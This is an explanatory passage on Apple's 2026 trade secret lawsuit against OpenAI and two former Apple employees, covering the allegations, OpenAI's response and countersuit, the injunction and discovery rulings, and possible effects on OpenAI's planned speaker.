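Apple sued on 10 July 2026, four days before Bloomberg's report about the speaker. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names as defendants OpenAI, io Products, Tan and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January. Neither Ive nor Evans Hankey, who reportedly leads development of the speaker, is a defendant. Apple says the case is unrelated to its agreement to offer ChatGPT in its own software.

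Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop after leaving and discovered in February that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly wrote "LOL" to a colleague who was still at Apple, then downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards. Apple also says he advised the colleague on how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention.

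The accusations against Tan concern recruitment. Apple says he used its internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring "actual parts", such as batteries and circuit boards, to interviews for "show and tell". Apple also alleges that he and others at OpenAI gave recruits an internal Apple document about exit procedures before they resigned.

Two further allegations involve suppliers. Apple says that OpenAI had one of its partners carry out a secret metal-finishing process after misleading the partner into believing that Apple had agreed. OpenAI also allegedly used inside knowledge to question a power and battery supplier. These claims may matter most for the speaker, which reportedly has a battery and a metal body. But Apple does not say that the speaker uses its metal finish or any other particular secret. It admits it has "virtually no visibility"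 into what happens inside OpenAI and hopes to learn more through the lawsuit.

### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets. On 3 August it published a reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), with emails and text messages that it says undermine the complaint. The messages support OpenAI on some points but don't settle others.

Apple and OpenAI disagree about whether Apple tried to settle the matter privately. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February and got no response. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyer confused two surnames, emailed the wrong person and described a phone call that never took place. The published emails confirm that the lawyer thanked OpenAI's general counsel for a call that had actually been with a former Apple employee. But the lawyer explained the next day that he had misdirected only that message. The general counsel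 had also received an earlier email about former employees keeping confidential information, and the published emails don't show OpenAI replying to its substance.

OpenAI also says Apple had told it that Apple was "resolving any issues". In the email, those words describe the former employee's offer to cooperate with Apple. OpenAI may well be right that Apple had not yet raised its specific accusations against Liu and Tan, but the email would not have given OpenAI much reason to think Apple's concerns were over.

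The text messages are more helpful to Liu. They show Apple employees asking him for files and technical explanations until March, weeks after he left. OpenAI says former employees often keep access to Apple files because Apple does not manage its systems properly. This could explain why Liu still had some access and discussed Apple projects. It doesn't explain the downloads that Apple says began around 9 February, which none of the published messages mention.

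OpenAI offers less evidence about Tan. It says he has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, but its post does not address the alleged requests for parts. In court, OpenAI has accused Apple of trying to stop employees from leaving and of presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss the case.

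### Why hiring Apple's staff is not enough

Apple is suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. It must show that it owns specific information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it, and that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must also show that each defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly, and knew or had reason to know that this was wrong.

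For the metal finish, Apple would have to identify what was secret about the process and show that the partner had promised to keep it confidential and that OpenAI knew this. The law allows a company to buy an iPhone, take it apart and work out how Apple made it, or to invent the same process independently. The law firm MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI* predicts that OpenAI will argue that it developed its hardware itself, that its engineers relied on general professional knowledge, and that Apple has not identified its secrets precisely enough.

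Apple says at least 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, but this proves little because California law generally lets people leave for a competitor. Mark Lemley, a Stanford Law School professor, said that hiring many employees, or "coaching" them on how to leave, is not illegal in California and may even be good business practice (Stanford Law School, *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*). He told Reuters that OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

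OpenAI has already won a similar case, in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused it of hiring staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version in June and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

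Apple's allegations go beyond ordinary interview questions. An interviewer can reasonably ask a candidate to describe a battery project, but asking for the battery itself is much harder to defend if the part is confidential. Apple also personally accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, which would make it harder for OpenAI to blame a few junior employees.

In an earlier trade secrets case, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred a company that labels data for AI developers from using information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a rival's employee. The judge issued the order in April 2026 (Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026)).

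### From the injunction request to the countersuit

Apple asked OpenAI for five commitments before seeking an injunction. 9to5Mac reports that, by Apple's account, OpenAI agreed to three: not to access or use Apple's confidential information, to stop any use already under way, and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's systems. By August, they were arguing mainly about how Apple could check that OpenAI wasn't using its secrets.

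Apple asked Judge Edward Davila for a preliminary injunction on 3 August, and OpenAI opposed it on 31 August. Davila had taken over the case in July, as Mendes reported in *Apple's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI reassigned to new judge* (2026). Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) noted that both companies could have to reveal how they recruit staff and develop hardware if the case reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

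Davila ordered some of that disclosure on 13 October. OpenAI had to produce certain documents on a faster timetable, and Apple gained access to testimony from OpenAI employees. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports that Apple did not get everything it had requested. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that Davila called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken". He did not find that OpenAI had destroyed anything.

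At a hearing the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less keen on a forensic inspection of every device and repository that might contain Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI had only a few bad apples, not 400, and that Apple would limit its inspections to them.

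A judge's remark at a hearing is not a ruling, and even a preliminary injunction would not establish that OpenAI had stolen anything. To get an injunction, Apple would normally have to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order was in the public interest. A weaker case that raised only serious questions could succeed if the balance of hardship was sharply in Apple's favour. In the iyO case, Thompson relied on earlier rulings that an injunction does little harm to a defendant who sincerely intends to obey the law. Davila could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI, which says it has no interest in Apple's secrets.

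After his remark, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. It also agreed to make forensic images, or complete copies, of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Copying a device preserves the evidence on it but does not by itself let Apple search it. OpenAI's promise is not an admission that it has Apple's secrets, although the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) presents it as a seeming admission. OpenAI had made much the same promise in August while denying that it had any.

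A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI had told the court that an employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI and then back again had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. OpenAI alleged that the files included images of unreleased hardware and information about suppliers, and that the employee had presented its plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against its own staff. Both companies deny responsibility for what their new hires brought with them.

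In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. OpenAI countersued on 27 November. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*, counts 12 counterclaims, including accusations that Apple pressured shared suppliers and read a former engineer's messages. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of setting up departing employees to be accused of theft. Apple called the countersuit a distraction.

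The claim about messages may concern Liu. In a 27 January text that OpenAI published, he suggests that a former colleague sign him out of iMessage on a laptop, because material from his new company might appear there. Much of Apple's evidence comes from messages left on its work devices, so its case could weaken if a court rules that Apple had no right to read some of them.

It is unclear whether Davila has since ruled on the injunction or on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. Defendants usually file counterclaims with their formal answer to a complaint, often after a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The countersuit may therefore mean that at least part of Apple's case is going ahead, but OpenAI could also have chosen to file early.

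### What the Apple case could do to the speaker

The case may not change the speaker. If OpenAI is telling the truth, its engineers already aren't using Apple's secrets, so an order not to use them wouldn't change their work. The reported schedule has not visibly slipped either. On 6 December, almost two months after OpenAI's undertaking and more than a week after the countersuit, Gurman was still reporting a 2027 release.

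A redesign becomes more likely if the disclosed documents or copied devices show that Apple's information shaped the product. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks an injunction could materially delay or disrupt OpenAI's hardware programme, depending on its scope. The effect would also depend on which part had to change. Engineers could perhaps replace a testing procedure in a few weeks without changing the speaker. A new metal finish would need fresh samples and durability tests, and possibly different factory equipment. Replacing a circuit board could also mean rearranging the parts around it. Any of these changes would cost much less before mass production than after. Buyers might never know about a redesign, since OpenAI has not shown the device to the public.

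OpenAI could lose suppliers over the dispute even without a court ruling. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI has chosen Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, for production, and two other Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components. Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Apple pressured shared suppliers to prevent it from building its devices. That claim is unproven, but a supplier that earns far more from Apple might turn down OpenAI's work without being asked, just to stay out of the dispute. Finding and testing a replacement could delay the speaker even if OpenAI won in court.

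A judge could also bar particular people from working on the project. The best-known example is *Waymo v. Uber*. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017 and accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving to found a startup that Uber later bought. The judge barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings, but did not shut down Uber's self-driving programme. Uber then fired him.

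Liu's alleged downloads resemble Levandowski's, but Levandowski ran Uber's self-driving programme, while Liu is one engineer in a large group whom OpenAI could probably replace without much delay. Removing Tan, who runs the hardware group, would be more disruptive, though Hankey and Ive could presumably continue working on the speaker. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, Davila can restrict someone's work if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, but not merely because of what they know.

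An award of money would affect the device less. Apple wants compensation for its losses and for anything OpenAI gained unfairly, or a reasonable royalty instead. As a hypothetical example, if a jury set a royalty of $5 per speaker and OpenAI sold five million, it would owe $25 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $75 million. OpenAI could pay this without changing the device, and might not have to pay until long after the first speakers went on sale.

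A settlement could come sooner. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Waymo and Uber settled in 2018, and Apple and the chip startup Rivos in 2024. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information in its vehicles. The Rivos agreement provided for a forensic examination of the startup's systems. A similar arrangement, perhaps with an independent examiner, could resolve Apple and OpenAI's disagreement over inspections, which has continued since August.

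Both companies have reasons to want such a deal. They are still partners, and neither wants its unreleased products discussed at a public trial. Investors in OpenAI's planned share sale would also prefer to know whether the company can freely sell its first major device. But Apple is under less pressure to settle quickly, because it already sells a home device and any delay to the speaker would give it more time without a new competitor.
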